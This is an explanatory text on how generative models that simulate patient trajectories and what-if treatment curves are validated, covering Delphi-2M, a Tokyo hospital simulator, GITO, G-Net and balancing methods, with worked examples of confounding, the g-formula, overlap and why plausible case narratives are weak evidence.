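Many models that sample futures use the same method as language models. They treat a health record as a sequence of *tokens*, each standing for something like a diagnosis, a range of laboratory values or a length of time. *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) describes several models of this kind, including ETHOS and Foresight. During training, the model learns to predict each token from those before it. To simulate a future, the program picks the next token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats this until the patient dies, goes home or reaches a time limit. Repeating the simulation from the same starting point gives a different future.

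The predicted risk of an event is the share of simulated futures that contain it. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) ran 20 simulations for each intensive care patient and counted how many ended in death. The predicted risk can therefore only be a multiple of 5%, and a patient whose predicted risk would be 10% over many simulations has about a 12% chance of showing no deaths in 20. The paper also excluded simulations longer than 4,096 tokens. If these mostly represent long and complicated stays, the remaining simulations could misrepresent the sickest patients.

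Errors can build up because the model uses its own predictions as input for later ones. If it adds 1 mmHg of error to its pressure forecast every hour and nothing corrects it, the forecast is 12 mmHg too high by hour 12. To measure this build-up, Mu and colleagues compared how well models predicted the next step from the patient's real history with how well they continued from their own earlier predictions until discharge. On a combined score with a maximum of 1, the team's own model fell from 0.839 in the first test to 0.765 in the second, a loss of 9%. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, lost 14%, and five other language models lost between 21% and 25%. All the models were given the tests and treatments that staff had actually ordered. A forecast at the bedside would probably drift more, because future tests and treatments aren't yet known.

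Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) simulate a hospital stay hour by hour in *EHR2Path*. Discharge is rare compared with routine changes, so the simulated stays tended not to end. The researchers therefore added a countdown of the hours remaining, which the model estimates itself and revises as the simulation proceeds.

Uncertainty can grow with the forecast horizon without the model being at fault, because patients' futures do diverge. Coverage, the share of patients whose outcomes fall within the predicted band, helps to distinguish this uncertainty from accumulating errors. If a model represents its uncertainty properly, the band widens with the horizon and still contains the intended share of patients, whereas coverage drops if errors are building up unnoticed.

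### How researchers validated Delphi-2M

*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that models that can simulate patients realistically also make it easier to produce trajectories that look plausible but are not clinically valid. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger tests of such a model. The same checks apply to its model, Delphi-2M, even though it simulates diagnoses over years and the septic patient's doctors needed a forecast of blood pressure over hours.

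Delphi-2M learned from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million British volunteers. Its inputs are each person's diagnoses, the age at which each first appeared, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. From these it estimates a rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. To simulate the next event, the program draws a random waiting time for each possibility, with shorter waits likelier at higher rates, and keeps the shortest. The chance that event j comes first is its share of the total rate:

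P(j) = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

If diabetes had a rate of 0.02 a year, heart attack had a rate of 0.01, and nothing else could happen, diabetes would come first two times in three. The program then adds the event to the history and calculates new rates, which can be very different. For one participant, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

Shmatko and colleagues first tested the model on 100,639 other participants. The average AUC for predicting the next diagnosis was 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that accuracy arises because doctors often record several related diagnoses within weeks while investigating one illness. The average fell to 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead.

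To test the model on a later period, the researchers gave it records up to mid-2020, skipped a year, and compared its predictions with diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. The average AUC was 0.69. Most of the 471,057 participants in this test had also been in the training data. The researchers then tested the model, without adjusting it, on the records of 1.93 million Danes who were not in the training data. The average AUC was 0.67, even though the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking.

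Delphi-2M's predicted disease rates closely matched observed rates within five-year age bands. The model performed about as well as established clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. It predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a routine blood test that reflects average blood sugar.

The simulated timelines were much less accurate for individuals than for the group. The test used one simulated future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 participants. Across the group, simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the real ones. But only 17% of diagnoses were correct in the first simulated year, and fewer than 14% were correct after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that chance plays a large part in who falls ill and when, so even a perfect model would often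 miss. Still, a single simulated timeline is not a reliable prediction of what a particular person will get. Because the test used only one future per person, it also could not show whether the spread of possible futures was right for anyone.

The model reproduces gaps in its data. UK Biobank volunteers are wealthier, more educated and more likely to be white than the British population as a whole. They had to be alive to join, mostly between ages 40 and 70, so earlier deaths are missing. There is also little data after age 80. The records contain only the first occurrence of each disease, so the model cannot simulate a relapse. The model also learned patterns that reflect how the records were kept. It predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital record as for people who had none, and the researchers think some such associations come from incomplete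 data.

### A hospital model from 2026

Akagi and colleagues' model is closer to what a ward would use. It simulates the next seven days in hospital, with laboratory values and times.

| | Delphi-2M, Shmatko and colleagues | Tokyo model, Akagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 402,799 British volunteers | 340,659 patients at one hospital |
| What it simulates | First diagnoses and death, over decades | Diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and discharge, over 1 to 7 days |
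| Later period | Diagnoses in 2021–22 | Admissions in 2023, after training on records to 2022 |
| Another population | 1.93 million Danes | None |
| Simulated futures per starting point | 1 | 256 |

The Tokyo test used 103,579 starting points from 7,907 patients. For eight outcomes, including death in hospital, blood transfusion and low sodium, observed-to-expected ratios were close to 1 at every horizon, and the full calibration curves also looked good. The model slightly overestimated abnormal laboratory results.

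Akagi and colleagues also checked coverage. At seven days, nominal and empirical coverage differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and the difference was no more than about 6 points at any horizon. But they checked coverage for the length of the simulated timeline, so the result doesn't establish that a 90% interval for a patient's sodium contains the real value 90% of the time. The model doesn't include vital signs, so it could not have forecast the septic patient's blood pressure. Its test patients were the ones who had most recently joined the hospital's records, so the results are less certain for patients with long histories.

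The frequencies of diagnoses, drug orders and tests in the simulations correlated with the real ones at above 0.98. These correlations are among the study's most striking results, but they are weak evidence about individual patients, because they would be the same if someone shuffled the simulated futures among the patients. Calibration and ranking are better evidence here, since both depend on matching the right future to the right patient.

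### Why good ranking does not validate a curve

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose two patients have pressures of 70 and 55 mmHg at hour 12, and the model had forecast 90 and 75. It ranked them correctly, so its AUC for detecting low pressure would be perfect. But both forecasts were 20 mmHg too high, and the second put a patient with dangerously low pressure well within the target range.

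A model that ranks possible diseases well can still be poor at predicting which one comes next. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.9 for predicting a person's next disease, but an F1 score of only 18% to 20%. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found, and its maximum is 100%. With so many possible diseases, a model can consistently rank the right one near the top but still usually predict a different one.

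Outcome scores also leave the predicted path untested. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) presents HealthFormer, which forecasts 667 kinds of measurement, including blood sugar and sleep. In four independent groups of people, it improved the prediction of 27 out of 30 disease and death outcomes. This is strong evidence that the model can identify who is at risk, but it doesn't show whether its forecast of someone's blood sugar is accurate. Feng and colleagues similarly criticize many studies that follow patients over time for scoring predictions only at fixed horizons, because a better score may only mean that the model makes better use of the information available at the start. Two models could be equally good at predicting who will die within 48 hours even if one forecasts that blood pressure will collapse in the first hour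 and the other forecasts that it will hold steady until the second day.

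## Checking a what-if trajectory

A what-if trajectory is harder to check than a forecast, because later readings can test only the curve for the treatment the patient received.

A model can forecast accurately and still produce invalid what-if trajectories. Staff reserve some strong drugs for the sickest patients, so patients who receive them often do badly. Learning this pattern helps a model predict deaths, but it may also make a helpful drug look harmful in the model's what-if curves.

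### Three queries that look the same on screen

Suppose a doctor changes "vasopressor: no" to "vasopressor: yes" for the septic patient, and the display redraws the curve. The new curve could mean different things depending on how the developer built the display.

A what-if trajectory may be the result of an *input edit*. The program changes one entry in the record, runs the model again and shows what the model predicts for a patient whose record contains the new entry. If many earlier patients with "yes" in a field were close to death, changing that field to "yes" raises the predicted risk. The edit doesn't have to match anything staff could do. For example, a user can add 15 years to a patient's age and get a new curve.

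A *counterfactual explanation*, like the six edits that lowered one patient's predicted probability of sepsis, starts from a desired output and finds changes to the input that would produce it. If a doctor asks what would bring the predicted risk below 20%, the answer might be "no vasopressor". This shows that the model associates the drug with higher risk, but stopping the drug for that reason could kill the patient.

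The doctor usually wants to know the *effect of a treatment*, which is how this patient would fare if staff started the drug now compared with if they didn't. Starting the drug changes more than one entry in the record, because it alters the heart rate and urine output over the following hours, and these affect what staff do next. Estimating the drug's effect also requires assumptions about why earlier patients did or didn't receive it.

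A reviewer can ask the developer how the model separates the effect of a drug from the reasons for giving it. If the program only changes the drug field and reruns the model, the curve shows only what the model predicts for the edited input, even if the display labels it a treatment effect.

### How an accurate forecast can reverse the truth

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 are severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, but nobody records severity. The doctors treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The treatment cuts deaths from 50% to 40% in severe patients and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

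| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| Everyone, as the records show it | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |
| If all 200 had the same care | 22.5% would die | 30% would die |

A model trained on these records has no data on severity, so it estimates a 33% risk of death for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. A display that changes only the treatment field would show treatment nearly doubling the risk of death. Treating everyone would actually lower that risk from 30% to 22.5%.

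The model is well calibrated as a forecast. If the same doctors make treatment decisions in the same way for another 200 such patients, about 33% of the treated and 18% of the untreated will die. The treatment field also improves the model's ranking of patients, from an AUC of 0.5 to 0.60, because whether a patient was treated is partly a sign of severity. More data would not help, since records of two million patients would give the same two percentages with greater precision.

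The error comes from the mix of patients. Both figures for treatment are averages of the same two death rates:

- among the patients doctors treated: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%
- if doctors treated everyone: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

This is confounding, because severity affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could compare treated with untreated patients at each level of severity, then average the differences, weighting each level by its share of all patients.

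Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the records include a blood test that is abnormal in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Comparing patients with the same test result, and then averaging over the results, gives death rates of 30.2% with treatment and 21.2% without. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 9, but treatment still wrongly appears to increase deaths. GITO uses 29 vital signs and laboratory values, along with fixed characteristics such as age, but having many variables doesn't show that they capture what the doctors were reacting to.

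### Three assumptions behind every treatment curve

Researchers rely on three assumptions to estimate treatment effects from records. Li, Shahn and colleagues (2020) state them in *G-Net* for a model that simulates patients under different treatment plans, and Zhang and colleagues make the same assumptions for GITO. Below, Hₜ is everything on record before the decision at time t, Aₜ is the treatment chosen at that time, and Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment plan a.

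**Consistency.** If a patient received plan a, the observed outcome is the outcome under plan a:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

This assumption fails when one label covers several treatments. GITO records a vasopressor only as given or not given, so a very low dose and a near-maximum dose look the same. Its vasopressor curve therefore doesn't correspond to any particular dose, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need extending to handle doses. They also assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which would be false if two patients needed the last ventilator.

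**Sequential exchangeability.** Among patients with the same recorded history, those who receive a treatment and those who don't would fare equally well, on average, under any given plan:

Y(a) ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The assumption requires that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices that are also related to the outcome. It fails for the 200 patients because severity is unrecorded. Feng and colleagues give more realistic examples, such as an informal impression of frailty or a family's wishes that nobody charted. No test on the records can confirm the assumption, because any such reasons would be missing from them.

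The history must also include only readings taken before the decision. GITO's data preparation fills some gaps with later readings, so a value measured after staff started a drug could appear in the history from before they started it. If the drug had already changed that value, the model would treat an effect of the drug as a reason for giving it.

**Overlap.** For every history that occurs, each treatment in the plan must have some chance of being chosen:

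P(Aₜ = aₜ | Hₜ) > 0

Fixed protocols break this rule. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital where creatinine above 3.0 always triggers dialysis. Its records contain no patients above that level who went without dialysis, so a "no dialysis" curve for such a patient has no direct support. Li and colleagues note that a model could still be right if it extrapolates correctly from other patients, but the records can't be used to check whether it does.

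Overlap shrinks as plans get longer. If staff have an 80% chance each hour of withholding a vasopressor from a certain kind of patient, only about 7% of those patients go twelve hours without one. At 50%, about one in 4,000 does. A twelve-hour curve can therefore be based on very few patients even when both options are common in any given hour.

### The g-formula for two decisions

Intensive care staff reconsider treatment every hour, and each decision depends partly on the results of the last one. Suppose 100 patients have identical records at hour 0, when none receives a vasopressor. By hour 6, blood pressure has fallen in 50 and recovered in the other 50. Staff then treat 40 of the patients with low pressure and 10 of those whose pressure has recovered. Among the untreated patients, 60% of those with low pressure die, compared with 10% of those whose pressure has recovered.

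A doctor with a similar patient asks what would happen without a vasopressor at either time. The death rate among patients who actually went without the drug underestimates the risk, since most of them went untreated because they were already better. Of these 50 patients, 10 had low pressure, of whom 6 die, and 40 had recovered, of whom 4 die, so the death rate is 20%. If staff had withheld the drug from all 100 patients, 30 of the low-pressure patients and 5 of the recovered ones would have died, a death rate of 35%.

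The *g-formula*, which the statistician James Robins introduced in 1986, gives the second answer. With L₁ for the patient's condition at hour 6, it is:

E[Y(a₀, a₁) | H₀] = Σ E[Y | H₀, a₀, L₁ = l, a₁] × P(L₁ = l | H₀, a₀)

The sum runs over every condition l the patient might be in at hour 6. The first factor is the average outcome for patients who reached that condition and then followed the plan. The second is the probability of reaching it after the first decision. For the 100 patients:

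0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.35

The misleading 20% uses the same death rates but weights them by 0.2 and 0.8, the proportions among patients whom staff left untreated. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) point out in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* that, in general, adjusting only for the history at the start is not enough when a plan has more than one step. The doctor also can't enter the blood pressure at hour 6 as another input, because nobody knows it at hour 0, so the method has to account for all the values it might take.

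With many measurements and dozens of time steps, nobody can work out the sum directly. G-Net approximates it by simulation:

1. Apply the doctor's plan to the patient's record to find the current treatment.
2. Predict the next set of measurements, and add a random error drawn from the errors the model made on patients it wasn't trained on.
3. Apply the plan to the simulated measurements to find the next treatment.
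4. Continue to the end of the period.
5. Repeat the whole simulation, for example 100 times, and average the results.

The plan can be a rule, such as "give half a litre of fluid whenever mean pressure is below 65". A rule is closer to real care than a fixed schedule because the treatment responds to the simulated patient's condition.

G-Net's weakness is that it must predict, at every step, every measurement that affects later treatment. The version that Li and colleagues tested also used the same spread of random errors for every patient, although unstable patients are surely harder to predict than stable ones.

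Hess and colleagues' IGC-Net reaches the same answer by working backwards. For the 100 patients, it would first estimate the death rate without treatment for each condition at hour 6 (60% and 10%), then average those estimates over everyone untreated at hour 0, which gives 35%. It doesn't have to simulate the measurements in between.

*Recurrent marginal structural networks* use weights instead. Staff left only one in five low-pressure patients untreated, so each untreated low-pressure patient counts five times. Each untreated patient whose pressure had recovered counts 1.25 times. The weighted death rate is (6 × 5 + 4 × 1.25) / 100, again 35%. Over many steps the weights multiply, and a few unusual patients can determine the result.

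### Methods that hide the treatment from the model

Several well-known systems instead use a method called *balancing*. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020) describes one of them, the *counterfactual recurrent network* (CRN). The CRN condenses a patient's history into a latent state. From this state, one network predicts the next outcome and another predicts which treatment the patient received. Training favors latent states that make the outcome easy to predict and the treatment hard to predict. Researchers hope that if the latent state doesn't reveal who received the drug, treated and untreated patients with similar states will be comparable.

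*Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and trains the latent state so that the guesses about treatment become evenly spread across the options. During training, GITO draws random samples of 200 latent states from each treatment group and penalizes differences between the samples' distributions, instead of using a guessing network.

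Balancing can remove the information needed to correct the error. Suppose the hospital had recorded severity for the 200 patients. Because doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, any latent state that distinguishes the two groups also helps predict the treatment. A perfectly balanced state must therefore discard severity. The outcome network then has only the treatment to use, and it will predict 33% deaths with treatment and 18% without. Real systems don't discard everything that predicts treatment, because they are also trained to predict outcomes, but it is hard to know how much they discard.

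The 2020 CRN paper states that its training removes the bias from confounding, but later work disputes this. Hess and colleagues class CRN and the Causal Transformer among methods that fail to adjust properly, so some error would remain however much data they had. *Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (2024) points out that the theoretical guarantees for balancing cover only a single treatment decision, and that balancing can add bias when the latent state loses information. *DeepBlip* (2025) also describes CRN's approach as heuristic. The critics have the stronger theoretical argument, but CRN and the Causal Transformer are still commonly used for comparison, including in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026).

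Zhang and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They argue that earlier systems suppress the blood pressure patterns that show who needs a vasopressor, and they designed GITO to balance more gently. On intensive care records, GITO's latent states retained more information about blood oxygen and heart rate than those of a model trained with a guessing network.

GITO still departs from the g-formula when it predicts a curve over several hours. At each step it adds only the predicted blood pressure and the chosen treatment to the patient's history. It doesn't predict how heart rate or blood oxygen would change, although both could influence what happens next. It also continues from a single predicted blood pressure instead of averaging over the possible values, and that prediction may be a value no real patient would have.

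### Scoring what-if curves on simulated patients

Nobody can treat the same patient in two ways over the same twelve hours, and a large database doesn't change that. Zhang and colleagues trained GITO on patients from Boston and applied it to patients in the Netherlands, where its errors were up to 11.5% lower than those of comparison models. This is useful evidence about forecasting, but only for the treatments the patients received.

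A simulator removes this obstacle because it can run the same patient from the same starting point under different plans, giving a correct answer to check each predicted curve against. Li and colleagues used CVSim, a set of equations for the heart and blood vessels, to generate 10,000 patients. Treatment followed a rule resembling usual care, in which fluids or a vasopressor became more likely as blood pressure fell. They then switched test patients halfway through to one of two other plans, one of which withheld all treatment, and used G-Net to predict the rest of each trajectory.

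G-Net estimated the group's average course well, but its uncertainty estimates were less reliable. In all four versions of the model, the 50% intervals contained the true value less than half the time, partly because they ignored uncertainty about the network's parameters. An important advantage in this test was that G-Net's inputs included every measurement that influenced treatment, so sequential exchangeability held by design.

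Zhang and colleagues tested GITO on 10,000 simulated cancer patients, using equations for tumour growth under radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Larger tumours were likelier to receive treatment, and a number called γ set how strongly size mattered:

P(treatment) = σ(γ × (D / D_max − ½))

D is the tumour's average diameter over the past 15 days, D_max is the maximum diameter, and σ converts any number into a probability. When γ is 0, the chance of treatment is 50%. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) for predictions one step ahead. The comparison model, ACTIN, has the same design as GITO but uses a guessing network for balancing.

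| γ | Chance of treatment, smallest and largest tumours | Error, ACTIN | Error, GITO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 18% and 82% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 8% and 92% | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 3% and 97% | 2.76 | 2.74 |

GITO's error nearly quadruples as confounding increases, even though the model receives tumour size as an input and the simulated doctors base their choices only on it. A likely cause is limited overlap between treated and untreated tumours. At γ = 7, large tumours almost always receive treatment, so the model has few untreated ones to learn from. Using hospital records would add another problem, because some of the doctors' reasons for treatment would be unrecorded.

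GITO did better than ACTIN at longer horizons, with errors 14% to 17% lower for predictions two to six steps ahead at γ = 5. But another experiment casts doubt on whether GITO's balancing method explains this advantage. At γ = 10, the average error was 4.15 with a guessing network, 3.26 with no balancing and 3.23 with GITO's method. Nearly all the improvement came from removing the guessing network, and GITO's balancing reduced the error by about another 1%.

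Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, which compared CRN and the Causal Transformer with and without balancing. When confounding was weak, balancing made little difference. When it was strong (γ = 10), removing balancing reduced the Causal Transformer's error five steps ahead from 7.49 to 5.08, while CRN's rose from 7.33 to 7.73. Results varied widely between runs, so the individual comparisons are uncertain. On real intensive care measurements combined with simulated outcomes, both models did slightly better without balancing.

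They also tested methods that adjust in other ways. At γ = 10, G-Net's error was 5.47, and a simple linear model with weights did best at 4.62. With weak confounding, both did worse than CRN and the Causal Transformer, and G-Net did very badly when it had only a short history. *Deep-learning technique predicts clinical treatment outcomes*, an article from MIT IMES, whose researchers helped develop G-Net, reports that G-Net outperformed CRN on simulated tumours but needs more work before doctors can use it for real patients.

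No method performed best in every setting, so a developer should show results under several strengths of confounding and at the prediction horizon the display will use. A simulator contains only the biology and treatment rules its designers put in, so success in it is weak evidence about real patients, though a model that fails in a simulator is unlikely to do better on a ward.

### Editing the records of COVID-19 patients

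Akagi, Seki and colleagues, who built the Tokyo hospital simulator, tried what-if queries on real records in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026). They took 195 admissions for COVID-19 in 2023, changed one entry in each record and simulated the next seven days 256 times. They raised the patient's age by up to 15 years, creatinine by up to 5 mg/dL, or C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation in the blood, by up to 200 mg/L.

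Since nobody could observe what would have happened to these altered patients, the researchers checked whether the results moved in the direction that medical knowledge suggests, and most did. Simulated deaths rose with both CRP and creatinine. Prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir rose with CRP and fell with creatinine, which fits the advice at the time to use the drug cautiously in patients with poor kidney function. The results for age were less clear. Deaths rose most clearly when the researchers added 15 years to patients' ages, and neither remdesivir use nor length of stay showed a consistent trend.

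Raising CRP in the input while leaving the rest of the record alone shows what the model predicts for patients with such a record, but not that CRP itself causes deaths or that a drug that lowers CRP would prevent them. The fall in remdesivir prescriptions is a prediction about what doctors do, which suggests that the model has learned how they behave as well as how the disease progresses.

Checking the direction is a weak test, because a model that has learned only associations will also predict more deaths among sicker patients. The researchers suggest that the missing age trends may reflect a cohort that was already old and discharge rules that kept even mild cases in hospital. They may be right, but if a missing trend also counts in the model's favour, the test becomes very hard to fail. They also compared simulations of the edited records with real outcomes, but simulations of the unedited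 records would have been a better baseline. If the model overestimates deaths in general, even an edit with no effect would appear to increase them.

Akagi and colleagues did not simulate alternative treatments, although they regard this as a critical goal. They say it requires robust causal modelling and that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate the results. The remdesivir findings show why this caution is sensible. If doctors give the drug more often to patients with severe inflammation, and those patients die more often, adding a prescription for it to a record could raise the predicted risk of death even if the drug helps. This would be the same error as the 33% and 18% in the worked example.

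### Checks that are possible

**Overlap** is the easiest assumption to examine. The developer trains a separate model to predict, from each patient's history, how likely staff were to choose each treatment. Where that probability is close to 0 or 1, the records contain few comparable patients who were treated differently. For a twelve-hour plan, the developer should count the similar patients who followed it for all twelve hours. The worked example has only 20 untreated severe patients, 10 of whom died. Even if the records included severity, a 95% confidence interval for these patients' risk of death would run from about 27% to 73%.

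The display can show this number next to the curve, or omit the curve when the number is too low. Feng and colleagues also recommend that systems abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The developer should run the check on the recorded measurements rather than the latent states, because balancing deliberately makes the latent states of treated and untreated patients look alike. Zhang and colleagues show maps on which GITO's treatment groups are well mixed. The maps indicate that the training worked as intended, but a reader can't tell from them whether doctors ever gave both treatments to similar patients.

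**Sensitivity analysis** deals with reasons for treatment that nobody recorded. It can't detect them, but it shows how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst sees only the 33% and 18%, and suspects that doctors treated sicker patients. If severe illness raises the risk of death without treatment by 40 percentage points, the treated group would have had a higher death rate anyway, by 40 points multiplied by the difference in the share of severe patients:

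0.40 × 37.5 points = 15 points

The apparent harm of 15 points therefore disappears if severe illness is 37.5 points more common among the treated. Clinicians can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. In the example, the difference is 60 points (80% against 20%), which adds 24 points to the apparent harm, so the treatment lowered the risk of the patients who received it by 9 points. A result that a small hidden difference could overturn shouldn't guide treatment.

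**Comparison with a randomised trial** is the strongest of the three checks. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so both groups have about the same share of severely ill patients, whether or not anyone records severity. In a large trial on patients like the 200, about 22.5% would die with treatment and 30% without. The developer can select patients from the hospital's records who would have qualified for the trial, average the model's what-if predictions for them with and without treatment, and check whether the difference matches the trial's.

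An analysis must select patients using only what was known when the treatment was chosen. Zhang and colleagues included patients whose intensive care stays lasted between 30 and 60 hours. No trial could enrol patients that way, because nobody knows at the time of treatment how long a stay will last. If a drug affects how soon patients die or recover, selecting by length of stay can distort the comparison.

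The trial also has to be large enough. If the true benefit is 7.5 points and each group has 100 patients, the margin of error is about 12 points, so in some trials it would be hard to rule out the opposite conclusion with confidence. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin is about 4 points.

Matching a trial's average result doesn't validate the curve for an individual. A model that predicted a benefit of 7.5 points for everyone would match the average perfectly, even though severe patients gain 10 points and mild ones 5. To test whether a model can tell who benefits more, researchers can sort the trial's patients by predicted benefit and compare the trial's results in the upper and lower halves. This takes far more patients than checking the average. Even if the model separated severe from mild patients perfectly, a trial would need about 8,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting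 the 5-point difference between the two groups.

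## Testing whether a plausible clinical story is evidence

Developers can't use later readings to test a latent state or the curve for a treatment the patient didn't receive, so they often choose a patient, describe the case and point out that the curve fits it. That fit is evidence for the curve only to the extent that a wrong curve would have been less likely to fit.

### How much a plausible look should count

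In a hypothetical set of 1,000 curves, 700 are correct. Clinicians find 92% of the correct curves plausible, but they also find 85% of the wrong ones plausible because most errors are too small to notice or go in the expected direction.

| | Looks plausible | Looks implausible | All curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 644 | 56 | 700 |
| Wrong | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Share correct | 72% | 55% | 70% |

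A plausible look raises the probability that a curve is correct from 70% to about 72%. The size of the change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the pass rate of correct curves divided by the pass rate of wrong ones:

odds after = odds before × (0.92 / 0.85) = 2.33 × 1.08 = 2.53, or 72%

Passing a harder test would be stronger evidence that a curve is correct. If 80% of correct curves and 20% of wrong ones passed it, a pass would raise the probability from 70% to 90%, even though the harder test would reject more of the correct curves.

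If ten clinicians all found a curve plausible and their judgements were independent, the probability would rise to 84%. But clinicians with similar training tend to expect the same curve, so their judgements aren't independent and their agreement raises the probability by less.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the curve because it looked plausible. A developer who searches through thousands of patients can find one who fits the story whether the model is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the fit is almost no evidence that the model is good.

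### TrajSurv's two patients

Zeng and colleagues describe two intensive care patients, P1 and P2, to show that TrajSurv's latent paths follow the real course of an illness. The model uses data from the first 36 hours in hospital to predict survival afterwards. To interpret a path, the researchers label each region it crosses with the average organ scores of the 50 nearest latent states. The scores come from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 (worst).

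P1's path crosses a region of severe but improving neurological symptoms and then one of mild symptoms, and the model predicts a good chance of survival. The patient's SOFA scores are consistent with this, as is the discharge note, which describes neurological improvement after coronary bypass surgery. P2's path starts in a mild region and shifts suddenly to regions of multiple organ failure. This patient had no discharge note, so the researchers used the SOFA scores, diagnosis codes and survival time. They found these consistent with sepsis and a rapid decline, with death within 300 hours.

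Much of the agreement with SOFA results from how the model was trained and evaluated. Training pulled together latent states with similar SOFA scores, the region labels are averages of SOFA scores, and the researchers then compared those labels with the patients' own SOFA scores. A match shows that the model can place a patient near others with similar scores, but not that the path captures anything about the illness beyond SOFA. The discharge note, diagnosis codes and survival time are more independent evidence.

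P1's improvement also has a simpler explanation. SOFA rates the nervous system by the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of how awake and responsive a patient is. Patients who have just had heart surgery are usually still sedated, so they score badly at first and improve as they wake up. TrajSurv's 53 inputs for this dataset don't include the coma scale, so the model must have estimated P1's neurological state from other measurements. It may have detected a recent heart operation from the pulmonary artery pressures, which staff often monitor after one, and produced the path such patients usually follow. If so, it might have produced much the same path for a patient who had a stroke during surgery and didn't wake up normally.

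Severe bleeding or heart failure can also damage several organs within a day, so P2's path isn't specific to sepsis. The suddenness of the shift is also weak evidence, because patients in this dataset had usable measurements for an average of only four of the 36 hours. How abrupt a change looks between two measured hours depends partly on the interpolation.

Zeng and colleagues give no rule for choosing the two patients. TrajSurv correctly orders about 80% of comparable patient pairs by survival, so it would be easy to find one patient who was predicted to do well and survived, and another who was predicted to do poorly and died. Even if P1 and P2 had been picked at random, the fact that both fit would be compatible with a misfit in up to 78% of patients (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

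The same paper contains better evidence, drawn from many patients. It sorts the latent paths into four groups and reports that survival differed significantly between them. Survival was highest in the group that started severely ill and improved quickly, and lowest in the group that stayed severely ill. The researchers also found that distances between latent states matched differences in severity more closely than differences in how severity was changing. Both case stories describe change over time, so this finding is a reason for more caution about them.

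### GITO's four curves and their narrative

Zhang and colleagues say they required their septic shock patient to have received a vasopressor and ventilation at some times and neither at others, and to have an intermediate predicted risk of going back on the ventilator. The records also had to show a successful recovery without more vasopressor, which they say allowed them to validate the model's preferences in retrospect. Requiring this recovery made it very hard for the case to count against the model, because all four of GITO's curves rose.

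| What might have happened | How it could have supported the model |
|---|---|
| Pressure recovers without more vasopressor (the actual outcome) | The no-treatment curve predicted it |
| Pressure recovers after more vasopressor | The option ranked first worked |
| Pressure exceeds 85 mmHg after more vasopressor | The vasopressor curve predicted the overshoot |
| Pressure stays low or falls | It couldn't, since no curve predicted it |

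The selection rule excluded the last row, but Zhang and colleagues still write that the clinicians' conservative choice and the patient's recovery corroborate the clinical relevance of the model's reasoning. The recovery fits the no-treatment curve, but the vasopressor had the highest preference, at 40%, so the outcome counts slightly against the ranking, if anything. It would be more useful to report how far, in mmHg, the measured pressure was from the curve for the treatment the patient received, and whether a "no change" forecast would have been closer.

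GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, wrote the narrative after receiving the four predicted curves, the diagnosis and the scores of the five most influential variables. Its task was to describe the curves, so the narrative's agreement with them is not independent evidence that they are correct. One of the charts it received showed the full blood pressure record, with the baseline and follow-up periods marked, so GPT-4o may also have had access to the recovery.

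Parts of the narrative would fit almost any measurements. It describes a heart rate of 68 beats per minute, low but rising, as "potentially indicating compensatory responses". Septic shock usually speeds up the heart, so a rate of 110 would have fit that explanation better. The narrative also cites a stable tidal volume (the size of each breath) and a rising respiratory rate as support for vasopressors, without explaining why.

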